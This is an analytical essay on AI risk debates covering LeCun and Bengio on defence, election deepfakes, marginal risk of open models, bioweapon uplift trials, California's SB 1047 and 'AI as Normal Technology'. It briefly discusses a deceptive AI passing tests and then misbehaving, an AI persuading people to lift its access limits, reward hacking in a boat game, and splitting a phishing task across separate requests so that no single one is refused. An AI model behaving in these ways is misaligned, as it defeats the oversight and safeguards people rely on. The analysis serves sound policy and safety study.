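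LeCun also claimed, wrongly, that no country had ever used biological weapons, because none could protect its own people from them. Japan's army spread plague in China during the Second World War. He is right that the danger to the attacker discourages most users, and Bengio agrees in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* (2024). But Bengio points out that a rogue AI can't catch a disease, so this danger would not discourage it. It would not discourage a person who is willing to die either.

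### What the defenders would need

Even if good people outnumber bad ones, they may not have more computing power at the place under attack. When LeCun claimed in 2019 that the defending machine would always win, he assumed that both sides had similar resources. Most owners of good AI will use it for their own work, whereas an attacker can direct all their computing power at a single hospital. The hospital's defence depends on its own equipment and staff, however many well-meaning AI users there are elsewhere.

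Bengio thought in 2023 that a large and diverse set of safe AIs would help against a rogue one of comparable ability. He worried most about a discovery that suddenly put one system far ahead of the rest. LeCun answers that others would soon catch up, but the three months it took to copy AlphaGo would be a long time in a conflict with a much more capable system. Even without such a lead, the attacker can choose a weapon that favours attack. Bengio gives the example of a pathogen that someone develops in secret and releases all at once, before defenders have found a cure.

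Some targets also have to be defended without a single failure. A spam filter that misses one message in a thousand is still very useful. But suppose a defence stops 99.9 per cent of attempts to break into a laboratory's computers, and one success is enough to steal a dangerous design. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent. Real attempts are not fully independent, since a defender who notices one can block others like it, and a good defence can have several layers. Even so, the defence has to be far more reliable than a spam filter, and LeCun gives no reason to expect that in every field.

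A formula that Bengio proposed in 2023 shows how much depends on defence. He asked experts to estimate four probabilities:

- *A*: within ten years, a midsize company could afford to build superhuman AI.
- *B*: if so, someone deliberately orders such a system to do something catastrophic.
- *C*: if so, someone makes such a system autonomous and dangerously misaligned.
- *D*: if either happens, existing defences prevent the catastrophe.

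The overall risk is then roughly *A* × [1 − (1 − *B*)(1 − *C*)] × (1 − *D*).

LeCun's premises about ambition and goals are reasons to make *C* small, and his police argument is a reason to make *D* large once good AI counts among the defences. If, purely for illustration, *A* is 50 per cent, *B* is 90, *C* is 10 and *D* is 90, the risk is 4.55 per cent. Lowering *C* to zero reduces the risk only to 4.5 per cent, because malicious people remain, while raising *D* to 99 per cent reduces it to below half a per cent. For anyone who believes that someone will try to use AI for mass destruction, nearly all the reassurance therefore has to come from the defences rather than from the claim that machines have no ambitions.

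The defence needs AI that reliably obeys its owners. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes (2023), in *Munk AI debate*, observes that good people can't use powerful good AI to stop bad AI if nobody knows how to build it. He thinks LeCun's design would produce systems that pursue their own interests with callous disregard for humanity, while LeCun thinks it would produce obedient ones. If Byrnes is right, the AI meant to police bad AI would be just as unreliable, so LeCun can't fall back on it if his premise about goals is false.

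LeCun told Fridman that open systems could have a minimum set of guardrails that everybody agrees on. But a criminal can remove the guardrails from an open-weight model, however well they resist clever prompts. LeCun's design might stop a customer from misusing a company's AI, but only the defenders' AI would help against someone who runs and alters a private copy.

### Why LeCun fears concentration of power more

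LeCun accepts that open models will bring some misuse because he thinks the concentration of power through proprietary AI is worse. He called it "a much bigger danger than everything else" on the Lex Fridman Podcast.

LeCun expects people to get nearly all their information through AI assistants. He argues that no company can build an unbiased assistant, because people disagree about what bias is. If a few companies supply all the assistants, they will influence what everyone reads and believes. Democracies deal with biased newspapers by having many of them, and he wants many assistants for the same reason. Few organisations can afford to train a large model from scratch, but thousands can adapt a published one. One of his examples was a project to adapt Llama 2, one of Meta's open models, to all 22 of India's official languages.

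LeCun made the same argument at the United Nations in New York on 23 June 2026 (*UN Open Source Week 2026 Part 1*; date from Richardson, 2026). By then he feared companies in China as well as on the American West Coast, and he warned that their control of information would endanger culture, democracy and human rights. He called the dangers of cyberattacks and bioweapons "very, very widely overstated" and compared restricting AI for security reasons to restricting the printing press in the 15th century. At the VivaTech conference in Paris that year, according to French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*, he accused companies like Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal and saw a "superiority complex" in the idea that only a few can be trusted with AI.

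The printing press comparison holds for a model that only passes on what is already in libraries, which is how LeCun describes most of what language models do. But an AI agent, unlike a book, can carry out its own instructions. LeCun also makes an exception for coding, and breaking into computers is largely a matter of writing and understanding code. He told the UN that defenders can use the same AI to find and fix their weaknesses, and that the good guys are "certainly" faster, smarter and more numerous. But every organisation that runs the faulty software has to install the fix, and attackers can still exploit the weakness in any that haven't.

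The fear of concentrated power is reasonable, and Bengio shares it. He doubts that publishing models prevents it, because the rising cost of training leaves immense power with the few organisations that can pay. Meta's history supports his view. LeCun argued vehemently inside the company for the release of Llama 2, but the decision was Mark Zuckerberg's, and Meta has since retreated from openness, as French Tech Journal reports. The leading open models now come from Chinese laboratories.

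LeCun's remedy is Project Tapestry, which he helped to start after leaving Meta. Each participating country or institution would train a shared model on its own computers and exchange only the model's parameters, so its data would never leave its control. The AI Alliance's *Frontier · Sovereign AI* reports a first trial in which four sites in India, Australia and the United States trained shared models this way. If the method works at full scale, a group of smaller countries could own a leading model without depending on any one company's generosity.

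Bengio would instead restrict access only for superhuman systems that nobody has shown to be safe. He wants the organisations that build them to answer to a range of outside interests, and trustworthy researchers to have controlled access. This would still allow diverse assistants. LeCun told the UN that small models, some of which can run locally, are enough for many uses in farming, and a model that identifies crop diseases is of little use to a terrorist. But he also said that people will "just use the best system that's around". If so, weaker open models would not break the companies' hold on information, and he must also defend publishing the most capable models, which carry the greatest risk of misuse.

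## 2024: Election deepfakes, open models and the California safety bill

LeCun told TIME that voters' own AI assistants would block a propagandist's messages. Oren Etzioni was less confident. In 2019 he was among the first researchers to warn that AI would speed up the spread of disinformation. By mid-2023 he feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings or videos made with AI) would swing a major election, according to The New York Times' *An A.I. Researcher Takes On Election Deepfakes*.

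Etzioni's fear of propagandists is consistent with his view of AI takeover. In the essay *AI Won't Exterminate Us, It Will Empower Us* (2014), he argued that the popular fear of AI confuses intelligence with autonomy. A program can be very good at solving problems without having its own goals, so a person has to supply them, and that person may be malicious. Russell's coffee robot example is also a reply to this argument, because the robot's goal came from a person.

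### TrueMedia.org

Etzioni founded the non-profit TrueMedia.org in January 2024 with money from Garrett Camp, a co-founder of Uber. In its launch announcement, which GeekWire reported, the organization predicted "a tsunami of disinformation" in that year's election because AI had made deceptive media cheap to produce.

A journalist could submit a picture, video or sound recording, and TrueMedia would run it through several detectors at once. Etzioni told Marketplace that some of the detectors were TrueMedia's own and others came from commercial vendors. About 40 start-ups were working on deepfake detection at the time, and none had a fully reliable method. TrueMedia opened its tool to news organisations in April and to everyone on 18 September, seven weeks before the US election.

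The tool analysed more than 60,000 items before Etzioni closed the service in January 2025 and published its code. He told GeekWire there had been plenty of deepfakes but no tsunami, and acknowledged he had been wrong. He said society was still unprepared for a large, coordinated attack, and that its absence in 2024 "doesn't mean that it's not coming".

Unlike Etzioni's original warning, the new one has no date by which events could refute it, so it is as hard to disprove as the extinction warnings that Ng calls vague. Georgetown University has since taken over the project.

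### The 78 deepfakes

Kapoor and Narayanan had predicted in 2023 that AI would not bring a wave of effective misinformation. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they compared that prediction with the 2024 elections. They used WIRED magazine's collection of known uses of AI in elections around the world. They judged whether each of the 78 cases was intended to deceive and, for those that were, estimated the cost of making similar content without AI, for instance by hiring a voice actor or a Photoshop expert.

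They found no deceptive intent in 39 of the 78 cases. Candidates or their supporters used AI for campaigning in 22 cases, and in 19 of those they were apparently trying to improve their material rather than mislead anyone. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, used a clone of his voice to read out typed messages. In Venezuela, journalists used AI avatars as presenters to avoid government reprisals.

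The other 39 cases were deceptive, including four financial scams that used fake videos of politicians. None would have cost more than a few hundred dollars to imitate without AI. The News Literacy Project, which documented misinformation about the American election, found seven times as many cheap fakes (simple edits made without AI) as AI fakes. One cheap fake was a speech by Kamala Harris, slowed down to make her seem to slur her words.

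The best-known deepfake of the year was a phone call that used a clone of President Biden's voice to tell people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. The New Orleans street magician who made the recording said it took 20 minutes and cost one dollar, according to PolitiFact. The political consultant who hired him faced a $6 million fine and 13 felony charges. Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that an impersonator could have recorded the same message, and that rules against such calls already existed.

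Kapoor and Narayanan attributed AI's small effect to the nature of demand for misinformation. People look for claims that fit what they already believe, and partisans will accept a crude fake if they like its message. Extra fakes compete for the same partisans' attention, and opponents are hard to convince even with a good fake. They concluded that political misinformation is not mainly an AI problem, and that the remedy is stronger journalism and democratic institutions.

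The study shows that the known fakes were few and easy to replace. It does not measure how many votes or beliefs they changed, and a database of known cases leaves out fakes that nobody recognised. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that entries might be missing, but noted that a German Marshall Fund list covering a longer period had only 133 entries.

The cost comparison is also less convincing for a thousand fakes than for one. A thousand different recordings would cost $300,000 to make by hand at $300 each, but only $1,000 at the magician's price of $1 each. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that the difficult part is getting people to see the material, and that AI does not make this cheaper. AI agents that run social media accounts could weaken that reply, because they can distribute messages as well as write them.

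### Election evidence since 2024

Later research confirms that much political AI content is not meant to fool anyone, but gives a different reason. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) draws on interviews with creators of political media in India and with fact-checkers and other defenders there and in Taiwan. Creators often made their use of AI obvious, or used it to promote their own side, because a deceptive attack could bring legal trouble or ruin their reputation. The study contrasts this reason with explanations based on quality, cost and distribution, which it attributes to Kapoor and Narayanan, among others. If creators hold back because they fear these consequences, anonymous or foreign creators have less reason to.

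In experiments published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues asked voters to talk with a chatbot that argued for one candidate. Before the 2024 American election, a chatbot arguing for Harris moved likely Trump voters about four points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, opposing voters shifted by about ten points.

These results weaken the idea that AI can only give partisans more of what they already want. They don't directly contradict Kapoor and Narayanan, who were writing about false information, because the chatbots argued mostly with facts. The participants had also agreed to a conversation, whereas a campaign would have to find willing listeners.

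A deepfake of the kind Etzioni feared appeared in Ireland in October 2025, days before the presidential election. It was a fake news bulletin that showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won with 63 per cent of the vote, so the result is little evidence of what such a video could do in a close contest.

### How to measure the risk of an open model

Kapoor and Narayanan asked what the maker of each deepfake could have done without AI. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani, Narayanan and 22 co-authors applied the same question to open-weight models. They defined **marginal risk** as how much an open model adds to the risk of deliberate misuse compared with closed models or existing tools such as web search. They left out AI takeover, which they called speculative.

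They accept that developers can't recall an open model or monitor its use. To find out how much that matters for a particular kind of misuse, they propose six steps. One of their own examples is fake sexual images of real people:

1. **Identify the threat.** An analyst should say who would do what, and with what resources. Here, individuals and online groups make images of celebrities or of people they know.
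2. **Describe the existing risk.** People were making such images with Photoshop long before open image models existed. By 2020, a bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualised images of women with older technology.
3. **Describe the existing defences.** Social media platforms can remove the images, and a non-profit called Stop NCII coordinates removals across platforms. The software that makes them is already widespread and runs on ordinary computers.
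4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** Users can train an open model to produce images of a specific person. Once someone shares the altered model, people with no technical skill can use it, and there are already real victims.
5. **Ask how well defences can adapt.** Withdrawing the models is not feasible, since many run on a laptop or phone. Platforms can still act against models altered for this purpose and against the images themselves.
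6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** Better safeguards on future models won't affect those already in circulation, and abusers can move to anonymous or encrypted services.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that open models add considerable risk in this case and that defence is hard. They concluded the opposite about automated searches for software flaws. Attackers and defenders had used such tools for years, and defenders could run them on their own code first. No attacker was known to have used an open model this way. But this second conclusion assumed that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not greatly change the balance between attackers and defenders.

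The two examples show how LeCun's case for openness could be tested and proved wrong. He defends open models in general, but this method can show that openness is harmless for one kind of misuse and harmful for another.

### Gaps in the earlier studies

Kapoor and colleagues also applied their steps to seven earlier studies, one for each type of misuse, and judged six incomplete. A study of personalised phishing did not examine whether messages written by an open model would get past existing email filters. One on disinformation showed that AI made propaganda cheaper to write, but did not address the cost of distributing it or whether it worked. One on cyberattacks gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any.

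The exception was a study of computer-generated child sexual abuse material. It measured how common such material already was, traced most of it to a family of open image models, and examined the harm to children and the extra work for moderators and police.

Kapoor and colleagues stressed that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong. Most of the seven studies were not designed to measure marginal risk, so the result mainly shows how little anyone knew about it in early 2024, not that the risk was low.

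Marginal risk can also mislead when analysts reset the baseline with each release. Suppose each new open model makes some attack 10 per cent more likely than the last one did. Each increase looks minor, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely (1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.59). A comparison with the tools available before the first release would reveal this. Kapoor and colleagues allow different baselines, and the choice can greatly change the estimated risk. They also acknowledge that their method can't assess unknown dangers or weigh a model's risks against its benefits.

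### AI and biological weapons

Two experiments published in January 2024 compared a language model's help to what anyone could find on the internet, which the study of biological weapons that Kapoor and colleagues reviewed had not done.

The RAND study that LeCun cited gave small teams up to seven weeks to plan a fictional attack. Some teams had only the internet, and others also had a language model. Experts who scored the plans found no statistically significant difference between the two groups. OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. With GPT-4, accuracy on a ten-point scale rose by 0.88 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither increase was statistically significant.

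Kapoor and colleagues took these results as a sign that AI gave attackers little extra information. They added that information may not be the main obstacle, and that the stronger defences may lie later in the process. Narayanan and Kapoor developed this second idea in 2025 as downstream defence.

Newer models have changed the results of written tests. In May 2025 Anthropic reported a small trial in which people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet averaged 25 per cent, and those who also had Claude Opus 4 averaged 63 per cent. Anthropic then released the model under stricter safeguards because it could no longer rule out that such help was dangerous. In a larger study by Scale AI and SecureBio from early 2026, novices with language models were about four times as accurate on biology problems as those with only the internet.

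Laboratory work has shown much less benefit from language models. The research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 novices in the summer of 2025, using harmless tasks that resemble steps in producing a virus. Four people with language models (5.2 per cent) completed the core tasks, compared with five who had only the internet (6.6 per cent).

These results support LeCun's point that instructions are not enough to build a weapon. But with so few successes, the trial could not rule out a substantial benefit from AI. The researchers pooled the separate tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They tested only novices, using models from mid-2025, which are weaker than today's. A biologist who already has the manual skills might gain more from better planning.

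Comparing AI with the internet also does not measure the total risk. If some novices can complete difficult laboratory work without AI, that is a reason to control dangerous materials even if AI adds no risk.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047 in February 2024. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a threshold of computing power. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, test each model before release and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harm". The final text, which appears in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), lists these critical harms:

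- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it;
- other harms of similar gravity.

Most of this is misuse. The clause on models with limited oversight covers rogue AI, but would also cover an agent that a criminal had released. The bill included a form of marginal-risk test by excluding harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, an earlier draft covered only harms that would be "significantly more difficult to cause" without the model.

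Fei-Fei Li opposed the bill in an article on 6 August, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm…* (Li, 2024). She objected that it would hold a model's original developer liable for other people's misuse, which no developer can fully predict. She also wrote that a compulsory "kill switch" would devastate open-source development and that the bill would cripple academic research. She found it most alarming that the bill ignored bias and deepfakes. Li had a stake in the outcome, since the investors in her company, World Labs, included Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that campaigned against the bill.

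Some of Li's objections were mistaken or overstated. The final text required developers to be able to shut down only the models under their own control, and Marcus wrote in *Dear Fei-Fei* that he read the then-current version the same way. No university was close to spending $100 million on a model, though Li warned that greater public investment could change that. Her point about liability was stronger. Mark Lemley, a law professor, said in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that open-source developers can't track how others change their code, and that compliance would remain a significant burden despite amendments.

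Ng objected mainly that the bill regulated a technology instead of its applications. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if motor makers were liable for every harmful use, they would close down or make motors too weak to be useful. He cited Narayanan and Kapoor's argument that safety is a property of applications, not models.

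The comparison with a motor exaggerates the bill, which covered only catastrophic harms and, in its final form, required reasonable care rather than a guarantee. An AI model could also supply much of the skill needed to make a bomb, while a motor supplies little. Fertiliser is a closer comparison. Farmers use ammonium nitrate to grow crops, but many governments restrict its sale because a few buyers turn it into explosives.

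In *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, Ng also made the practical objection that developers would have to certify, under penalty of perjury, which harms a model might cause, although leading researchers did not know. He worried that a jury might decide years later that a developer's precautions had been unreasonable. Legislators removed the perjury penalty before the final vote, but what counted as reasonable remained uncertain.

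Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024) reported that more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies had signed a statement that powerful models "may soon pose severe risks", such as wider access to biological weapons. Hinton endorsed it. According to VentureBeat, LeCun replied that many of the bill's supporters had a "distorted view" of what AI would soon be able to do, which he blamed on inexperience, naivety and overestimates of their employers' lead. But Hinton is not inexperienced, and a forecast of slow progress is a reason to delay a law rather than to reject any law.

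### The case for the bill, and the veto

Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) argued for the bill largely on grounds of misuse. In *Letter to CA state leadership*, which Stuart Russell and the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig also signed, they warned first of attacks on infrastructure and dangerous weapons, and then said that autonomous agents would add to the danger. The four called the bill "the bare minimum" because it required no licence and let companies assess their own risks. They wrote that if the dangers were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. But companies would have to pay for audits and lawyers even if the dangers were imaginary.

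Bengio (2024) answered Li separately in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an article that Wiener's office helped to arrange. He gave the example of an open model that people were using on a massive scale to make child sexual abuse images. Its terms of use prohibited this, but the developer could no longer take the model back. Bengio supported open source in general, but wanted a democratic process to decide when a model was too dangerous to publish.

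Many others besides Li, Ng and LeCun opposed the bill. An *Open Letter* asking for a veto had 228 signatories, with Berkeley computer scientists listed first. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a co-author of the marginal-risk paper, took a middle position. He told Fortune (2024) that he agreed with the aim of making developers more accountable, but thought the bill reflected a misunderstanding of how people build and share models.

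Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest models, although smaller, specialised ones might be equally dangerous, and that it ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting. His point about smaller models could justify a broader law than the one he rejected. Ng celebrated the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, where he called for rules based on "science, not science-fiction" and quoted Newsom's demand for evidence. But Newsom had also written that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that he disagreed with people who saw no problem to solve.

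### Opposing the bill while fearing bad actors

Ng and LeCun could fear criminal uses of AI and oppose a bill about weapons and cyberattacks without contradiction, because they doubted that AI would make such catastrophes much more likely. Li objected that the bill did not address misuse that was already happening.

Ng argued that the law should stop the people who do harm. In *Regulate AI Applications, Not Technology*, he praised a federal ban on fake product reviews and the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would penalise people who make or distribute sexual deepfakes without consent, whether they used an AI model or Microsoft Paint. Ng also doubted that a model could distinguish a spammer from a real customer who wants help with a review. Congress did not pass the DEFIANCE Act that year, but in May 2025 the Take It Down Act made it a federal crime to publish such images.

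This answer works for fraud, fake reviews and sexual deepfakes, where each offence does limited damage and the courts can often find someone to punish. It works much less well for the harms SB 1047 addressed. Punishment does not deter an attacker who expects to die or has a foreign government's protection, and no fine can compensate for mass casualties.

Opponents can answer that governments should control dangerous materials and protect infrastructure instead of regulating models. That answer is consistent with fearing bad actors, provided the opponents support such controls. Ng said he would welcome three measures: a ban on sexual deepfakes, standard ways of marking AI-generated content, and more money for safety research and testing. Only the research and testing would do much about weapons or cyberattacks, and neither would stop a developer from releasing a model that failed its tests.

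Exactly a year after the veto, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not make them liable for what users do. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes both expert-level help with weapons and a model "evading the control" of its developer or user.

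## 2025: "AI as Normal Technology" and its ranking of risks

The fight over SB 1047 united researchers who doubted that AI would cause a catastrophe, but they had no common theory of what it would do instead. Narayanan and Kapoor tried to supply one in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published on 14 April 2025. By coincidence, it came out two weeks after *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over the job of improving AI and, in the worse of two endings, replaces humanity. Readers have treated the two works as rivals ever since.

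### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so a normal technology can have large effects. They use the term to describe today's AI, to predict its foreseeable future and to recommend that people treat it as a tool they can keep under control without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) admitted that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. A normal technology can also cause serious harm. In the journalist Derek Thompson's summary of their view, new technologies often go through a period of safety chaos before regulation catches up, as American meatpacking and coal mining did.

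Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to change society over decades because a new capability has to pass through several slow stages. Researchers invent a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use them, and finally organisations and laws adapt. Nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station, electricity had barely raised productivity, because factory owners gained little from it until they rebuilt their factories around production lines.

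Safety concerns slow adoption further. The company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet spotted the infection. Narayanan and Kapoor expect failures like this to make organisations slow to trust AI with decisions where mistakes are dangerous.

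They also separate what an AI system can do from its power to change the world. They expect capabilities to keep increasing, perhaps indefinitely, but think people can stop a capable system from gaining dangerous power by limiting what it can access. Auditors can test the system before release, monitoring software can alert a person when the system behaves oddly, and a circuit breaker can halt it when it crosses a preset limit, much as stock exchanges suspend trading in a crash.

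LeCun's case against AI takeover depends on machines that obey. Narayanan and Kapoor rely instead on limits to a machine's access, which work whatever its goals are. Their argument fails if the machine can get around those limits, for instance by persuading a person to remove them.

"AI as Normal Technology" predicts that AI will not be much better than trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It criticises a 2024 study of AI persuasion because some of the volunteers had nothing to lose and others risked only a small sum, such as a £20 bonus that would go to charity. The study is therefore weak evidence about whether AI could persuade an engineer to hand over control of a power station, but its flaws do not support the paper's prediction either.

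### Accidents and arms races

The essay covers five risks: accidents, arms races, misuse, misalignment and systemic risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect companies to prevent many accidents because unreliable products lose customers. They want safety regulation where this incentive falls short.

An arms race could undermine this if careless companies beat careful ones. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that the opposite happened with self-driving cars. Waymo was cautious and became the market leader. Cruise was more aggressive, lost its licence and fell behind. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notoriously lax about safety. They concede that caution did not win out in social media. When a car crashes, people can usually find out what went wrong, but researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms do, so the companies faced less pressure to make them safe.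 Narayanan and Kapoor expect some uses of AI to resemble cars and others to resemble social media.

Narayanan and Kapoor see little reason for countries to race to deploy unsafe AI, because the country that deploys it suffers most of the accidents. They compare AI to nuclear power, which never set off an arms race, rather than to nuclear weapons. But they exclude military AI from the essay, saying it involves classified capabilities and needs a deeper analysis.

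This is a large exclusion. An army may have strong reasons to give machines control of weapons before its rival does, and Richards and colleagues had named autonomous weapons as one of the few ways AI could kill many people. Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance about takeover therefore applies only to civilian AI.

### Why a model can't recognise misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that training models to refuse dangerous requests can't be the main defence against misuse, because whether a request is harmful depends on context that the model often lacks. The phishing attack in their example has four steps:

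1. Scan social media profiles for personal information.
2. Pick out people who have made a lot of it public.
3. Write each of them a personal message.
4. Use the passwords they give away to get into their accounts.

The attacker's software connects the steps and can send each one to the model as a separate request, so no single request reveals the plan. The developer can make the model refuse to write any persuasive email, which also blocks honest marketers, or let it write them all, which helps the attacker.

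The developer could also give the model more context, such as the user's private data, so that it could judge the user's intentions. Narayanan and Kapoor reject this because it breaks the security principle of least privilege, that a program should have access only to what its task requires. A model with access to everyone's private data would be a target for thieves.

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that society should rely mainly on downstream defence, meaning protection at the point where an attack reaches its target. Against phishing, this includes email filters, browser warnings about malicious websites, operating systems that block unauthorised access, and staff training. Security engineers developed these defences over decades against human criminals and can adapt them to AI. Narayanan and Kapoor still support training models to refuse harmful requests, because it deters casual abusers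 and makes harmful or biased output less common.

The argument works best for the third step, since an honest person could make the same request. It works less well when an attacker gives the whole job to one AI agent, because an agent that collects strangers' passwords and then tries them on company accounts has plenty of evidence of a crime. The attacker can hide that evidence by dividing the work among several conversations or models, but the company that runs the model can look for suspicious patterns across a customer's requests.

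Some requests are also dangerous in almost any context. Few people need a detailed method for making a virus more contagious, and a developer could require those who do to prove who they are.

Narayanan and Kapoor add that restrictions can harm defenders. Google has used language models to improve fuzzing, which finds flaws in a program by feeding it unusual inputs. If developers made models useless for finding flaws, defenders would lose a valuable tool, while determined attackers could train their own models. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want analysts to measure the **offence-defence balance**, or whether a capability helps attackers or defenders more, rather than only how much it helps attackers.

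They apply similar reasoning to biological weapons. They call the risk real and expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but they deny that this makes bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk", because information about such weapons is already online. They want governments to control dangerous materials and equipment, and suppliers to screen orders. These measures would protect people regardless of where an attacker got the instructions.

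The comparison with the internet holds only if AI's marginal risk is small. Trials since 2025 have found that AI clearly helps people write plans, but have not found a clear benefit for laboratory work. If AI turns out to help attackers substantially, bioterrorism will be partly an AI risk, but controls on materials will still be among the best defences, because attackers need the materials to carry out even an excellent plan.

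### Misalignment as a speculative risk

Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers estimated that the asteroid YR4 had about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. It was already on a course that would either hit or miss, so the figure reflected only imprecise measurements, and further observations resolved the uncertainty. If an analyst puts the chance of nuclear war in the next decade at 10 per cent, however, the outcome depends on decisions that nobody has made yet, and more observations are unlikely to settle the question.

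Unlike nuclear war, the asteroid was a **speculative risk**, meaning that its true level could turn out to be zero. "AI as Normal Technology" puts catastrophic misalignment in the same category as the asteroid, because the argument for this risk depends on assumptions about AI systems that may be false and that researchers can investigate.

A speculative risk can still be large. Astronomers responded to the 2 per cent chance of an asteroid impact by making more observations, and Narayanan and Kapoor likewise want more money for research on AI risks. But AI risks, unlike an asteroid's course, depend on what people decide to build. Even if researchers showed that today's models never seek power, companies could train next year's models differently, so the uncertainty about AI also resembles that about nuclear war.

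The best-known story about misalignment concerns an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It decides that power would help, takes control of the world and uses up the resources people need to survive. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody would give such a system the chance. If a robot were told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, it might break traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. Organisations give a technology more important work only after it has done well at less important work, so a system with no common sense would fail early.

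Narayanan and Kapoor give a similar answer about systems that learn to maximise a single score. One such system, in a boat-racing game, circled endlessly to hit the same targets for points and never finished the race. They expect such AI agents to be more useless than dangerous in the real world.

These answers deal with foolish systems, but a deceptive one could pass early tests and earn people's trust, then misbehave once it had enough power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception. They call it a "mere engineering problem", though an important one, and note that developers already test for it. Testers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to look for deception. If the tests miss it, downstream defences remain, since a well-protected power station is harder for both criminals and rogue AI to break into.

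Their answer to the paperclip story therefore depends on their answer to deception, because gradual trust works only if testers can tell a safe system from one that is pretending to be safe. The essay contains little evidence that testers will still be able to do this when models are much more capable.

### Why systemic harms come first

Narayanan and Kapoor treat misuse as more real than takeover. They call the danger of bioweapons real, and catastrophic misalignment "by far" the most speculative risk they discuss. But they write that if AI is normal technology, systemic risks are "far more important" than catastrophic ones, which include both misuse and takeover.

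The ranking depends on AI being normal technology, so someone who doubts that has no reason to accept the ranking. Narayanan and Kapoor also don't rank the risks by severity. They think systemic risks are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, and they don't estimate how many people each risk would harm. A reader could accept all their facts and still worry more about one engineered pandemic than about a steady rise in inequality.

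"AI as Normal Technology" expresses more concern about people who use AI for their own ends than about a superintelligence. Its examples include terrorism and cyberwarfare, but it describes the most common as "extractive capitalistic practices that magnify inequalities". The concern therefore extends beyond misuse in the ordinary sense, because a company that uses AI to cut its workers' pay may be acting legally and without any wish to hurt them.

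Narayanan and Kapoor compare their view with that of the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who distinguishes a sudden AI takeover from an existential catastrophe that builds up gradually through many smaller harms. They want a similar shift of attention towards gradual harm, but note that Kasirzadeh's account still relies largely on attackers, such as hackers. Their own concern is "simply about the current path of capitalism". They cite the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality without anyone planning an attack.

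### Resilience against nonproliferation

People who fear a superintelligence have reason to keep powerful AI in a few hands, where governments can watch it. Narayanan and Kapoor call this nonproliferation, which includes export controls on hardware, licences to build powerful AI and bans on open-weight models. People who fear inequality and monopoly have reason to make AI widely available instead. Each policy can worsen the danger the other addresses, because nonproliferation strengthens the few companies that keep access, while open models could put a dangerous system beyond anyone's control. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a compromise between the two to work.

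Narayanan and Kapoor think policymakers can't choose by comparing the expected harm under each policy, because nobody can calculate it for AI. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car accident from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate the odds from the cards, but nobody has comparable cases or a precise model for an AI catastrophe. Estimates of the risk often differ by orders of magnitude, as LeCun's and Tegmark's did in 2023.

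They recommend **resilience** instead, which means strengthening society's capacity to absorb harm and recover from it. Their measures fall into four groups:

- **Protecting society's foundations**, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **Building knowledge and skills**, for example by funding research on AI risks, hiring technical experts in government and requiring developers of high-stakes AI to be open about it.
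- **Preparing for specific dangers** with early-warning systems, defences against known threats, compulsory incident reports and protection for whistleblowers.
- **Spreading AI and its oversight more widely** through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one.

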